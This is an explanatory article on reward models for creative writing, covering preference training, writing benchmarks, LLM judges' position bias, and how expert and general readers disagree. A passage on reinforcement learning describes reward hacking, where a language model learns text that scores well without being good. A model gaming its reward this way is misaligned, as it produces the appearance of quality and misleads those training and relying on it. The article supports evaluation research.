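# Reward models for creative writing and other tasks without correct answers

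## What is a reward model, and how is one tested on writing?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares responses to a prompt to predict which ones people would prefer. Developers use reward models to refine language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. After a language model has learned to continue text, further training can make its answers more helpful, safer or better written, but this training requires far more judgements than people can supply. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human comparisons, train a reward model on them, and use its scores where human judgements would be too slow or expensive. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

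Some tasks don't need a learned reward. A computer can run code against tests, or compare a final number with the known solution, and training can use the result directly. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Reward Models* that no such check exists for general-purpose training. Fiction, poetry, persuasive essays and humour are clear examples of tasks without one.

Writing is also one of the main things people use chatbots for. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of them. Writing alone made up 28.1% of messages, though its share fell from about a third to about a quarter over the last year of the study. By autumn 2026 it was probably near a fifth, since *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) put writing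 at about one in five consumer messages. Including company accounts might raise the figure a little, because writing is more common in work messages than in others, according to OpenAI's running series *Signals individual data* (2026), which excludes those accounts.

Little of this writing is literature. OpenAI's "writing" category covers editing text that a user supplies, personal writing, translation, arguments and summaries, and fiction. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (Orland, 2025) reports that editing made up 10.6% of conversations in the 2025 study and fiction only 1.4%. But *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found some form of fiction in more than a third of over 500,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT logs that users agreed to share. Heavy users dominate that fiction, and the count includes roleplay, which OpenAI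 files under self-expression.

### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. The better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". The label may come from a person, a check against a known answer, or another language model (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench 2*, 2025).

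The most common design starts from an existing language model. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on short stories. They added one linear layer on top of the language model's last hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed by the end of the text. The new layer turns that list into a single number, the score r. Training then adjusts the weights of the whole model until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

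To turn scores into a prediction, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one story scores 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model estimates a 69% chance that a rater prefers the first story.

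Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the rater chose the first story, the loss on this pair is −log 0.69, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If the rater chose the second, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. Training raises the chosen story's score relative to the other's in proportion to one minus the probability that the model gave to the chosen story, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the correction to the weights is larger in the second case. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and with confidence therefore hardly change it.

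The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so a score of 1.2 does not indicate whether a story is good in any absolute sense. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts, so it is risky to conclude that a sonnet is better than a joke because it scored higher. The 69% can reflect either doubt about which story is better or a real split among readers, and one number per response is not enough to distinguish them.

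### Scalar models, generative models and judges

A reward model that outputs one number per response is called a scalar reward model. Some papers call it a sequence classifier or a discriminative reward model. It scores each response separately, so the order in which two stories appear cannot affect the result. Its rankings are also always consistent, meaning that if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. It can rank 16 drafts by scoring each one once.

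A generative reward model outputs its preference as text. Fein and colleagues trained two versions. One produces only a letter, A or B, for the better of two stories. The other, trained on explanations by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, writes out its reasoning before giving the letter. Both versions take in the two stories together, which can lead to position bias, a tendency to pick the first or second response regardless of content. The researchers shuffled the order to guard against this. Comparing every pair among 16 drafts would take 120 comparisons, and the results can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

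An LLM judge is an off-the-shelf language model that someone prompts to compare or grade responses. Unlike a generative reward model, which also takes in two texts and returns a verdict, it has had no preference training for the task. Its standards come from the prompt and its general training. *RewardBench 2* ranks judges and trained reward models on one leaderboard. A judge may do poorly because its prompt is badly worded, and Fein and colleagues tried five prompts by hand before settling on one.

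### What the scores are for

The simplest use is best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt and used each of 113 reward models to select one, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. Reward models that scored higher on Malik and colleagues' benchmark also tended to select better responses, with a correlation of 0.87.

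Reinforcement learning also changes the language model. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Because a reward model is only an approximation, the language model can learn to produce text that scores well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Best-of-n selection can only pick an overrated draft from those already written, but reinforcement learning can keep moving the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates.

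Benchmark scores are a weaker guide when a reward model is used for training. Malik and colleagues trained language models with 17 different reward models, using a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Above a fairly low threshold, a better reward model brought almost no gain, and reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model being trained had started from different fine-tuned models, even if both came from the same base model and the reward model ranked near the top. None of the tasks in these experiments tested fiction or poetry, so the 0.87 correlation is not evidence about best-of-n selection among stories.

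### Accuracy, chance and error

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the labelled winner higher or names it as the better one. A model that guesses at random gets 50%. The size of the score gap does not matter, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 10.

Some tests offer one chosen response and three rejected ones, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. Scores in this format can't be compared directly with scores on pairs. A model that ranks the chosen response above any single rejected one 80% of the time would rank it above all three only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) if the three comparisons were independent. In practice the figure is somewhat higher, because all three comparisons involve the same chosen response. A score of 60% in the four-way format can therefore be a better result than 70%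 on pairs.

Every accuracy also has sampling error, since a different draw of test pairs would have given a slightly different number. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of pairs. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study from ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, introduced a benchmark of writing preferences with 1,200 English pairs. Its English poetry scores for reward models move in steps of four points, which implies about 25 poetry pairs. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,200 pairs and 10 points with 25. In nineteen tests out of twenty, a model that guesses will score between about 47% and 53% on 1,200 pairs. On 25 pairs, that range widens to between 32% and 68%, so a reward model that scores 64% on poetry may have no ability to judge poems.

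The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which they often are not. The *LitBench* test set has 2,480 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 1.0 point, but they come from only 3,543 stories. Many stories must therefore appear more than once, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The standard error also doesn't account for the choice of raters. More pairs from the same annotators would give a more precise estimate of agreement with those annotators, but wouldn't show whether other readers would have chosen differently.

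### General preference data and RewardBench

A general-purpose reward model learns mostly from data about chat, helpfulness, safety and correctness. Wang and colleagues used two typical collections. The Tulu 3 preference mixture holds 273,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The other pools 569,000 samples from several public sources, each rated on only some of 19 attributes, including helpfulness, coherence and instruction following. Malik and colleagues found that the Tulu data helped reward models most with factual accuracy, while another mixture, from the developer Skywork, helped more with safety and staying on topic.

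The standard tests have a similar emphasis. *RewardBench* (2024), by Nathan Lambert and colleagues, pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), by Evan Frick and colleagues, reports that it has 2,985 prompts in four categories, which are chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The coding items pair correct programs with buggy ones, and the safety items depend on whether a request should be refused. Frick and colleagues also found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF, which suggests that the test no longer usefully distinguished between strong reward models.

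Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished requests from real users. In every section except ties, the reward model must pick the best of four responses. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

| Domain | Prompts | What separates right from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on whether a response is accurate |
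| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote over answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics and human checks on when to comply or refuse |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer an altered prompt and miss the request |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are right, such as any colour of the rainbow |

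The 2025 paper's benchmark includes requests for a piece of writing in its "focus" section. The best reward model in the paper scored 98.4% there. But the wrong responses in that section stray from the request, and a reward model can detect that without being able to tell which of two stories that follow the request is better written. Malik and colleagues preferred tests of correctness because human preference labels introduce subjectivity. The ties section allows for several good answers, but a model gets credit for scoring them nearly equally, whereas a reward model for fiction has to rank responses that are all acceptable.

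### What writing lacks

Nothing in the right-hand column of that table works for judging the quality of a short story. A program can confirm that a story avoids the letter "u" or stays under 500 words, but not that its ending works. A majority vote over sampled answers doesn't help when every answer is different. A reference answer doesn't help either. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference answer, and two excellent stories on the same prompt may share almost none. Fein and colleagues note that earlier work on story generation found such measures of little use for open-ended writing.

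Without correct answers, researchers have to decide whose preferences to use. *Beyond Correctness* used 11 annotators from a professional annotation service, four of them for English. It calls them experts because they passed a qualification test and had eight hours of training, not because of published work or a writing degree. After an automatic filter removed responses with serious errors of grammar or fact, the annotators graded the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. LitBench took its labels from Reddit, where members of a writing forum vote for the stories they like. These votes are plentiful and come from people reading by choice, but they also depend on how many readers saw each story. For a separate check on machine-written stories, the LitBench researchers paid 46 online workers in the United States and Britain to judge pairs of stories, with 10 to 13 workers judging each pair.

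Accuracy on writing therefore always measures agreement with a particular group of people following particular instructions, so 75% agreement with Reddit votes means something different from 75% agreement with trained annotators. The rules for including a pair in the test also matter. *Beyond Correctness* kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response and the scores differed by at least one point, so its test leaves out pairs its raters did not agree on.

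## How often do general-purpose reward models pick the better piece of writing?

General-purpose reward models usually pick the better of two pieces of writing between 50% and 60% of the time, only slightly more often than chance, but good models score above 90% on RewardBench, which tests chat, safety and reasoning. Most of the evidence on writing comes from three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, which use different texts and raters.

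The earliest benchmark is the Writing Quality Benchmark. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) built it in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* by combining five existing datasets into 4,729 judgements of which of two responses to a writing instruction is better. They tested one general-purpose reward model, Skywork-8B-v0.2, which they chose because it ranked high on the RewardBench leaderboard. It scored 93% on RewardBench and 60.5% on the Writing Quality Benchmark.

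*Beyond Correctness* introduced WritingPreferenceBench in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026. The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses. Two creative-writing instructors drafted short outlines for 51 kinds of writing, including fairy tales, eulogies and advertising copy, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. On average, four scalar reward models picked the better response in 52.7% of pairs and 14 LLM judges did so in 53.9%, but one generative reward model reached 81.8% in English.

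The third benchmark, StoryRMB, covers only stories. It comes from *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) and contains 1,133 sets of four stories on the same premise, with one story in each set labelled as the best. Guessing would pick the best story 25% of the time. Seven general-purpose reward models picked it between 14.9% and 49.7% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, picked it 66.3% of the time.

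All three groups tested a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, so its scores offer a rough comparison between the benchmarks. It got 53.1% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench and 52.0% on the Chinese ones. On StoryRMB it got 31.0%, which needs converting because there are four stories to choose from. Suppose the odds that the model ranks the labelled winner above any one of the other stories are k to 1. Extending the Bradley–Terry formula to four stories gives:

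P(winner ranked first of four) = k / (k + 3)

A model that guesses at random has k = 1, which gives 25%. A score of 31.0% gives a k of about 1.35, which would mean a pairwise accuracy of k / (k + 1), or about 57%. The conversion is rough because it assumes the three rejected stories are equally easy to tell from the winner. Even so, it puts the Skywork model's pairwise accuracy between 52% and 61% on all three benchmarks.

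### Who decided which text was better

The five datasets in the Writing Quality Benchmark get their labels in different ways.

| Dataset | Judgements | Texts compared | Source of the label | Skywork-8B-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | A published author's paragraph and an AI version of it | Assumed: the author's is better | 90.3% |
| Art or Artifice | 144 | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | Majority of three experts | 68.1% |
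| LAMP-test | 1,206 | AI paragraphs, some revised by AI or by a professional writer | Majority of three professional writers | 54.2% |
| Style Mimic | 300 | An award-winning author's paragraph and a student's imitation | Assumed: the author's is better | 34.0% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | Two AI responses | Votes of ordinary users | 55.8% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues list the first four datasets as annotated by experts, meaning people with professional writing experience. But no expert compared the texts in Synthetic Mirror or Style Mimic. For Synthetic Mirror, the researchers took 280 paragraphs of *New Yorker* fiction by authors such as Alice Munro and Jhumpa Lahiri. They had two language models write new paragraphs with the same content and style, and always labelled the published paragraph as better. For Style Mimic, 28 master's students in creative writing imitated paragraphs by famous authors,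 and the original always counts as better.

These labels are probably right on average, but a good student can sometimes improve on a famous author's paragraph, and nobody checked for such cases. Skywork's choices matched the Style Mimic labels only 34% of the time. With 150 distinct pairs, that is almost four standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model tended to score the students' versions higher. Without ratings from readers, we can't tell how many of those choices were mistakes.

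The benchmark counts every pair twice, once with the texts in each order, except in LM Arena. Counting both orders helps check LLM judges, which can be sensitive to order, but it adds no information about a model that scores each text separately. Professional writers or other experts judged 675 distinct pairs, all in Art or Artifice and LAMP-test. Skywork agreed with them on about 56% of these pairs, which is the benchmark's most direct measure of how often a general-purpose reward model agrees with experts.

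Skywork agreed with ordinary users about as often. On the website LM Arena, people compare anonymous responses from two language models and vote for the one they prefer. From 100,000 votes on creative requests, Chakrabarty and colleagues kept English responses of moderate length with a clear winner, then used GPT-4o to remove requests that weren't really for creative writing. Skywork picked the users' choice 55.8% of the time. Its low scores therefore can't be entirely due to experts having unusual taste, although casual users' votes are also noisier and harder to predict.

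WritingPreferenceBench's trained annotators saw large differences between the texts. They scored each text from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative and fit for publication. *Beyond Correctness* reports that the chosen English texts averaged 2.91 and the rejected ones 1.60. A reward model that does no better than chance on these pairs is missing a difference that the annotators found fairly obvious. Part of the gap is probably luck, though, because the benchmark's one-point minimum favours pairs in which the annotators happened to be generous to one text and harsh to the other. New annotators would probably see a smaller gap.

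The labels in *Beyond Correctness* may reflect some ordinary competence as well as creative quality. The paper presents its pairs as free of objective differences in quality, because the automatic filter had already removed about 15% of the responses. But the annotators' criteria still included following the prompt, logical structure, accuracy and correct grammar. A response could get a 1 for being in the wrong language, or for a rigid layout with a subheading on every paragraph. If the labels do partly reflect competence, the low scores of general-purpose reward models are more surprising, because these models learn from data in which such faults matter.

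Language models helped produce some of StoryRMB's labels. For 624 premises, language models wrote all the candidate stories. Xia and colleagues had four other language models score these stories, then measured how well their rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is the share of story pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. An average tau of 0.6 means that about 80% of the pairs are in the same order. For the 230 premises where the average fell below 0.6, people ranked the stories from scratch. For the other 394, the researchers averaged the models' scores and asked people to confirm the ranking. If an annotator could not decide, the models' ranking stood.

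Another 600 premises came from WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts and stories from Reddit. The researchers put one human-written story next to three machine-written ones, assumed the human story was the best, and asked annotators to confirm it. The annotators were English students with bachelor's degrees. The researchers dropped the 91 sets that the annotators marked as unsure and kept the other 509, so the annotators apparently never recorded a machine-written story as clearly better. This is hard to believe for stories by amateurs, and it suggests that the annotators tended to accept the answer they were given.

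Language models' votes thus supplied the initial labels for about a third of the whole benchmark, but for 63% of the sets with only machine-written stories. This may favour LLM judges, because a judge whose preferences resemble those of the four voting models will agree with their labels even where readers would not. The 394 premises are also the ones on which language models already agreed with each other. Xia and colleagues found that an existing method of scoring stories with a language model picked the labelled winner in 94% of the all-machine sets, but in only 54% of those with a human-written story. The 94% is probably due in part to preferences that the scoring model shares with the voting models.

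GPT-4o's 66.3% on StoryRMB may overstate how well it predicts human readers. It wrote some of the candidate stories, and although it was not one of the four voters, its choices may resemble theirs. On the Writing Quality Benchmark, where random guessing would score 50%, GPT-4o scored 40.9% when given no examples.

### What the averages conceal

Skywork's 60.5% on the Writing Quality Benchmark is the plain average of its scores on the five datasets, so the 144 judgements in Art or Artifice together count as much as the 1,959 from LM Arena. Weighting each judgement equally would raise the result only slightly, to 62.6%. Removing Synthetic Mirror has a much larger effect, lowering the plain average to 53.0% and the weighted one to 53.9%.

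Synthetic Mirror could reasonably be left out. Its pairs always contrast a human text with a machine text, and the human one always wins, so a model can get a perfect score without judging quality at all. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, scored 100% on it. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that Pangram did little better than chance where telling human and machine text apart didn't help. Pangram's overall average was still 65.0%, higher than Skywork's.

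Dropping Synthetic Mirror also changes how the models rank. OpenAI's o1, which Chakrabarty and colleagues used as an LLM judge, scored 51.7% with the dataset and about 58% without it. Skywork beats o1 by almost nine points on the full benchmark but trails it by about five on the other four datasets. Neither ranking reliably shows which model judges writing better.

The 52.7% average on WritingPreferenceBench is the mean of eight scores, from four scalar reward models each tested in two languages. *Beyond Correctness* calls this result statistically indistinguishable from chance, but a single model scoring 52.7% on all 1,800 pairs would be about 2.3 standard errors above 50%. Some of the individual scores are much further from 50%. RM-Mistral-7B, a general-purpose reward model, scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, nearly nine standard errors above chance. Its 55.6% on the Chinese pairs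 is also better than guessing.

Nvidia trained one of the other three, AceMath-7B, to assess solutions to mathematics problems, so its 46.8% on English writing should not count towards an average for reward models trained on general preferences. The score shows that the ability to judge mathematics doesn't carry over to judging prose.

The English results also seem to contain an error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have different developers and very different sizes, yet the table gives them the same average, the same standard deviation and, to one decimal place, the same accuracy in seven of eight genres. Only their scores for functional documents differ, at 48.0% and 49.0%. Two unrelated models would almost never match this closely, so one row was probably copied from the other by mistake. The revised version still has the matching rows, and the *Beyond Correctness* project page also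 gives 46.8% for both models.

The suspect rows matter because they are the only results for scalar models below 50%. The paper's text puts three of the four models below 50% in their weaker language, but its table shows two. The paper also argues that bigger reward models do no better on writing, and in English this depends partly on Skywork-Gemma's 46.8%. Without both rows, only two English scores for general-purpose scalar models remain, 62.6% and 53.1%. They average about 58%, which is still poor but no longer looks like guessing.

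*Beyond Correctness* compares its 52.7% with 95% on RewardBench and reports a 42-point drop. The 95% is a general figure for reward models, not an average over the same four models. Skywork-8B-v0.2's drop of 32.5 points on the Writing Quality Benchmark, from 93% to 60.5%, is a fairer comparison because both scores come from one model. Without Synthetic Mirror, that drop is 40 points.

The accuracy of the 14 LLM judges on WritingPreferenceBench varied as much as that of the reward models. In English, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro was the best with 68.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.7%, and Qwen-3-235B was the worst with 46.4%. The top two judges were also among the 20 models that wrote the texts. If annotators liked those two models' writing and each judge favoured its own, both would score higher without being better at judging prose in general. Breaking down the results by who wrote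 each text would show how large this effect is.

On StoryRMB, three of the seven general-purpose reward models scored clearly below the 25% expected from guessing. The lowest, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, got 14.9%. Much of this is due to the human-written stories, which are the labelled winners in 509 of the 1,133 sets. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did far worse on these sets than on the others. A model that rejected the human story in all 509 sets and guessed in the other 624 would score about 14% overall (0.25 × 624 / 1,133). A score near 15% may therefore reflect a consistent preference against human-written stories, and is weak evidence of how the model ranks machine-written stories against each other.

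ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which combines separate scores for several attributes of a response, scored highest of the seven at 49.7%, or roughly 75% on pairs by the same conversion as before. ArmoRM, QRM, the smaller Skywork model and another reward model called GRM each have 8 billion parameters and started from a version of Meta's Llama 3. These four scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, so differences in training data or method must matter more than size. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested only Skywork, and another reward model of the same size might have scored very differently.

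Xia and colleagues also sorted the sets by which of five qualities most clearly separated the winner from the other stories. ArmoRM was right in 56.4% of the sets where that quality was fluency, but only 44.2% of those where it was characterisation. The next three general-purpose models also did better on fluency than on characterisation. Fluency is visible in almost any sentence, whereas judging a character requires following a story that may be thousands of words long.

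All the scalar models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones might do better, particularly if their training data include more creative writing.

### Does length explain the low scores?

Stories are much longer than the texts on which developers usually test reward models. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that responses average 195 tokens (words or word fragments) in RewardBench and 312 in RewardBench 2. The stories in StoryRMB average about 3,000 words. A reward model that works well on a paragraph might fail on a story that long simply because it was trained on few texts of that length.

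The Writing Quality Benchmark offers some evidence against this explanation. Skywork got 54.2% on the LAMP-test paragraphs, which have only 200 to 400 words, and 68.1% on the Art or Artifice stories, which have 1,500 words or more. The gap could be partly chance, because the Art or Artifice set has only 72 distinct pairs on 12 prompts. But the low score on LAMP-test shows that even short passages are hard for this model.

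Length can also distort accuracy when the better text tends to be the longer one. *Beyond Correctness* describes the pairs in WritingPreferenceBench as matched for length, and the researchers did check for large disparities. The published statistics don't fit that description well:

| Language | Chosen texts, mean words (standard deviation) | Rejected texts, mean words (standard deviation) | Median words, chosen and rejected |
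|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,450 (1,802) | 840 (593) | 962 and 792 |
| Chinese | 1,874 (1,968) | 1,458 (1,311) | 1,341 and 1,219 |

The average chosen text in English is 73% longer than the average rejected one. The medians differ by only 21%, so a minority of very long chosen texts must account for much of the gap. *Beyond Correctness* interprets the wider spread of lengths among chosen texts as a sign that creative work varies more in length than formulaic work. That may be true, but a rule that always picks the longer text could still score above 50%, so its accuracy would be a better baseline than a coin toss. If reward models are biased towards longer answers, as Xia and colleagues warn, that bias would have raised the models' scores on these pairs, and they would be worse at judging the prose itself than the scores suggest.

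### LLM judges in 2026

Chen and colleagues tested more recent judges in June 2026 on LongJudgeBench, a collection of long texts that includes research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and creative writing. The creative part is a sample of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, in both languages. They showed each judge every pair twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the results. They did not test scalar reward models.

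With a plain prompt, the eight judges scored between 51.1% and 63.9%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 52.7%. The standard error with 263 pairs is about 3 points, so GPT-5.2's result is consistent with guessing, and most of the differences between neighbouring judges are too small to reliably show which is better. Adding a written rubric to the prompt barely changed the average, which was just under 58% either way.

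The average is about three points higher than that of the 14 judges in the original study, when their English and Chinese scores are weighted by number of pairs. This is weak evidence of progress, because the two studies used different prompts and the sample is small. A comparison within one model family suggests that the set-up matters a good deal. On LongJudgeBench, Qwen3-32B scored 61.6% without step-by-step reasoning and 63.9% with it, while the much larger Qwen-3-235B scored only 46.4% in English and 50.5% in Chinese in the original study. More capable judges have come out since June 2026, so these results do not show the best an LLM judge can do now.

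Several judges showed strong position bias, often picking the text in the same position after the order was reversed. A judge that does this is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair. The published figures are therefore enough to calculate how often each judge was right on the pairs where it picked the same text both times.

| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs where the verdict changed with the order | Accuracy on the other pairs |
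|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar overall accuracy for different reasons. DeepSeek's choice changed with the order of the two pieces on 163 of the 263 pairs, but it matched the annotators' choice on 72 of the other 100. Kimi's choice rarely changed with the order but often differed from the annotators'. Someone using DeepSeek could therefore ask for each verdict in both orders and discard the pairs with conflicting answers, which would barely help with Kimi. The pairs on which DeepSeek was consistent are probably the easier ones, so the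 72% somewhat overstates its ability, and with only 100 pairs the standard error is 4.5 points.

Position bias complicates comparisons between LLM judges and scalar reward models, because the order of the texts doesn't affect scalar models. If position bias lowers a judge's accuracy, the judge may be better at evaluating writing than a scalar model with the same score.

Chen and colleagues divided the creative-writing pairs into four groups by length and found that longer pairs were no harder for the judges, and that some judges were more accurate on them. Those judges may prefer long texts, which would help them because the longest texts in WritingPreferenceBench are mostly winners, but longer texts could also give a judge more evidence of quality.

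Reference answers produced the largest improvement in LongJudgeBench. Seeing the correct answer raised judges' average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7% when they checked whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the right result. Chen and colleagues could not try this on the creative-writing pairs, because no suitable reference answers exist for them.

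## Do expert writers and ordinary readers prefer the same writing?

Expert writers and ordinary readers often prefer different writing. In one comparison, experts chose AI-written passages over human ones about 27% of the time, while ordinary readers did so about 57% of the time. The experts also agreed with each other much more than the ordinary readers did. A reward model that predicts one group's choices well may predict the other's poorly.

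### How much do experts agree?

The case for using expert labels goes back to psychology. Teresa Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique treats the combined judgement of experts in a field as the best measure of how creative a work is. The experts don't need shared criteria, but the method only makes sense if they mostly agree, because otherwise there is no combined judgement to measure.

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, added a fixed set of tests to this technique. With the help of eight creative-writing experts, they wrote 14 yes-or-no questions about a story, such as whether it has meaning beneath the surface and whether its world is believable to the senses. Ten other experts then answered the questions for 48 stories, with three experts reading each story. Four of the ten taught creative writing at universities, two were literary agents and four were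 writers with a master's degree in the subject. Twelve of the stories came from the *New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots, at similar lengths.

The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude's stories, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. These models are long out of date, so the pass rates matter less here than how well the experts agreed. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa averaged 0.41 over the 14 questions, which they call moderate agreement. The experts' counts of how many tests each story passed had a correlation of 0.69.

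Much of this agreement probably comes from the large gap between the magazine and the AI models. Suppose that every *New Yorker* story had the same chance of passing a given test, that the same was true of every story by any one model, and that the experts otherwise answered independently. Kappa would then depend only on the four pass rates:

κ = variance of the pass rates / (p(1 − p)), where p is their mean

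On the question about meaning beneath the surface, the pass rates were 88.9% for the *New Yorker*, 11.1% for GPT-4, 5.6% for Claude and 2.8% for GPT-3.5. Their mean is 0.271 and their variance is 0.128, which gives a kappa of 0.65, close to the measured 0.66. Over all 14 questions, the same calculation gives an average kappa of about 0.40, close to the measured 0.41.

The experts clearly agreed that *New Yorker* stories were better than AI stories from 2023. But these figures give little evidence that they would agree about two stories by the same model, which is the comparison that matters when a reward model scores a language model's drafts. The main exception is originality of theme, where kappa was 0.66, higher than the 0.43 that the pass rates alone would give.

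The same three language models also answered the questions as LLM judges, and their average kappas with the experts' majority answers were all between −0.01 and 0.04. A judge that passed every *New Yorker* story and failed every AI story would have scored far higher, so the models missed even the difference that the experts found obvious. Later judges have improved, but the ones Chen and colleagues tested were still only modestly better than chance.

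### Experts and general readers on the same passages

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of the two groups. In the study, 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of master's programmes in creative writing, each wrote passages of up to 450 words imitating well-known authors from a list of 50 that included Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts by the author being imitated and a description of what the passage should contain.

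In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. They did this for 30 living authors and left the passage to be imitated out of the training text. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. In some comparisons they chose the better-written passage, and in others the one closer to the author's style. No writer judged their own work.

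The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds that a reader chose the AI passage by the odds that the reader chose the human one. Readers had to choose one of the two, so the second odds are the inverse of the first, and the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. For writing quality, the experts' ratio was 0.13, so their odds of choosing the AI passage were 0.36, which means they chose it about 27% of the time. They chose the human passage less than three times as often as the AI one, though the paper describes the experts' preferences as six- to eight-fold.

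The paper gives percentages for the fine-tuned passages, and they fit this interpretation. The percentages below for the prompted passages are converted from the odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Chose AI, prompted | Kappa | Chose AI, fine-tuned | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |
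| Experts, closeness to style | 29% | 0.58 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General readers, closeness to style | 51% | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |

With prompting alone, experts leaned toward the human passages on writing quality, while general readers leaned toward the AI ones. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin. The share of choices favoring AI rose by about 31 percentage points among experts and 13 among general readers. Fine-tuning may not explain all of that change, because the fine-tuned condition covered only 30 of the 50 authors and one of the three models.

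A second report on the experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), suggests that fine-tuning closed the gap between experts and general readers. It used 131 general readers and counted the majority vote on each pair. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, and general readers in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, experts preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs and general readers in 68.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with only 90 fine-tuned pairs, a gap of about seven points is roughly one standard error, so the test could easily have missed a real difference, and the analysis with 516 general readers did find a difference.

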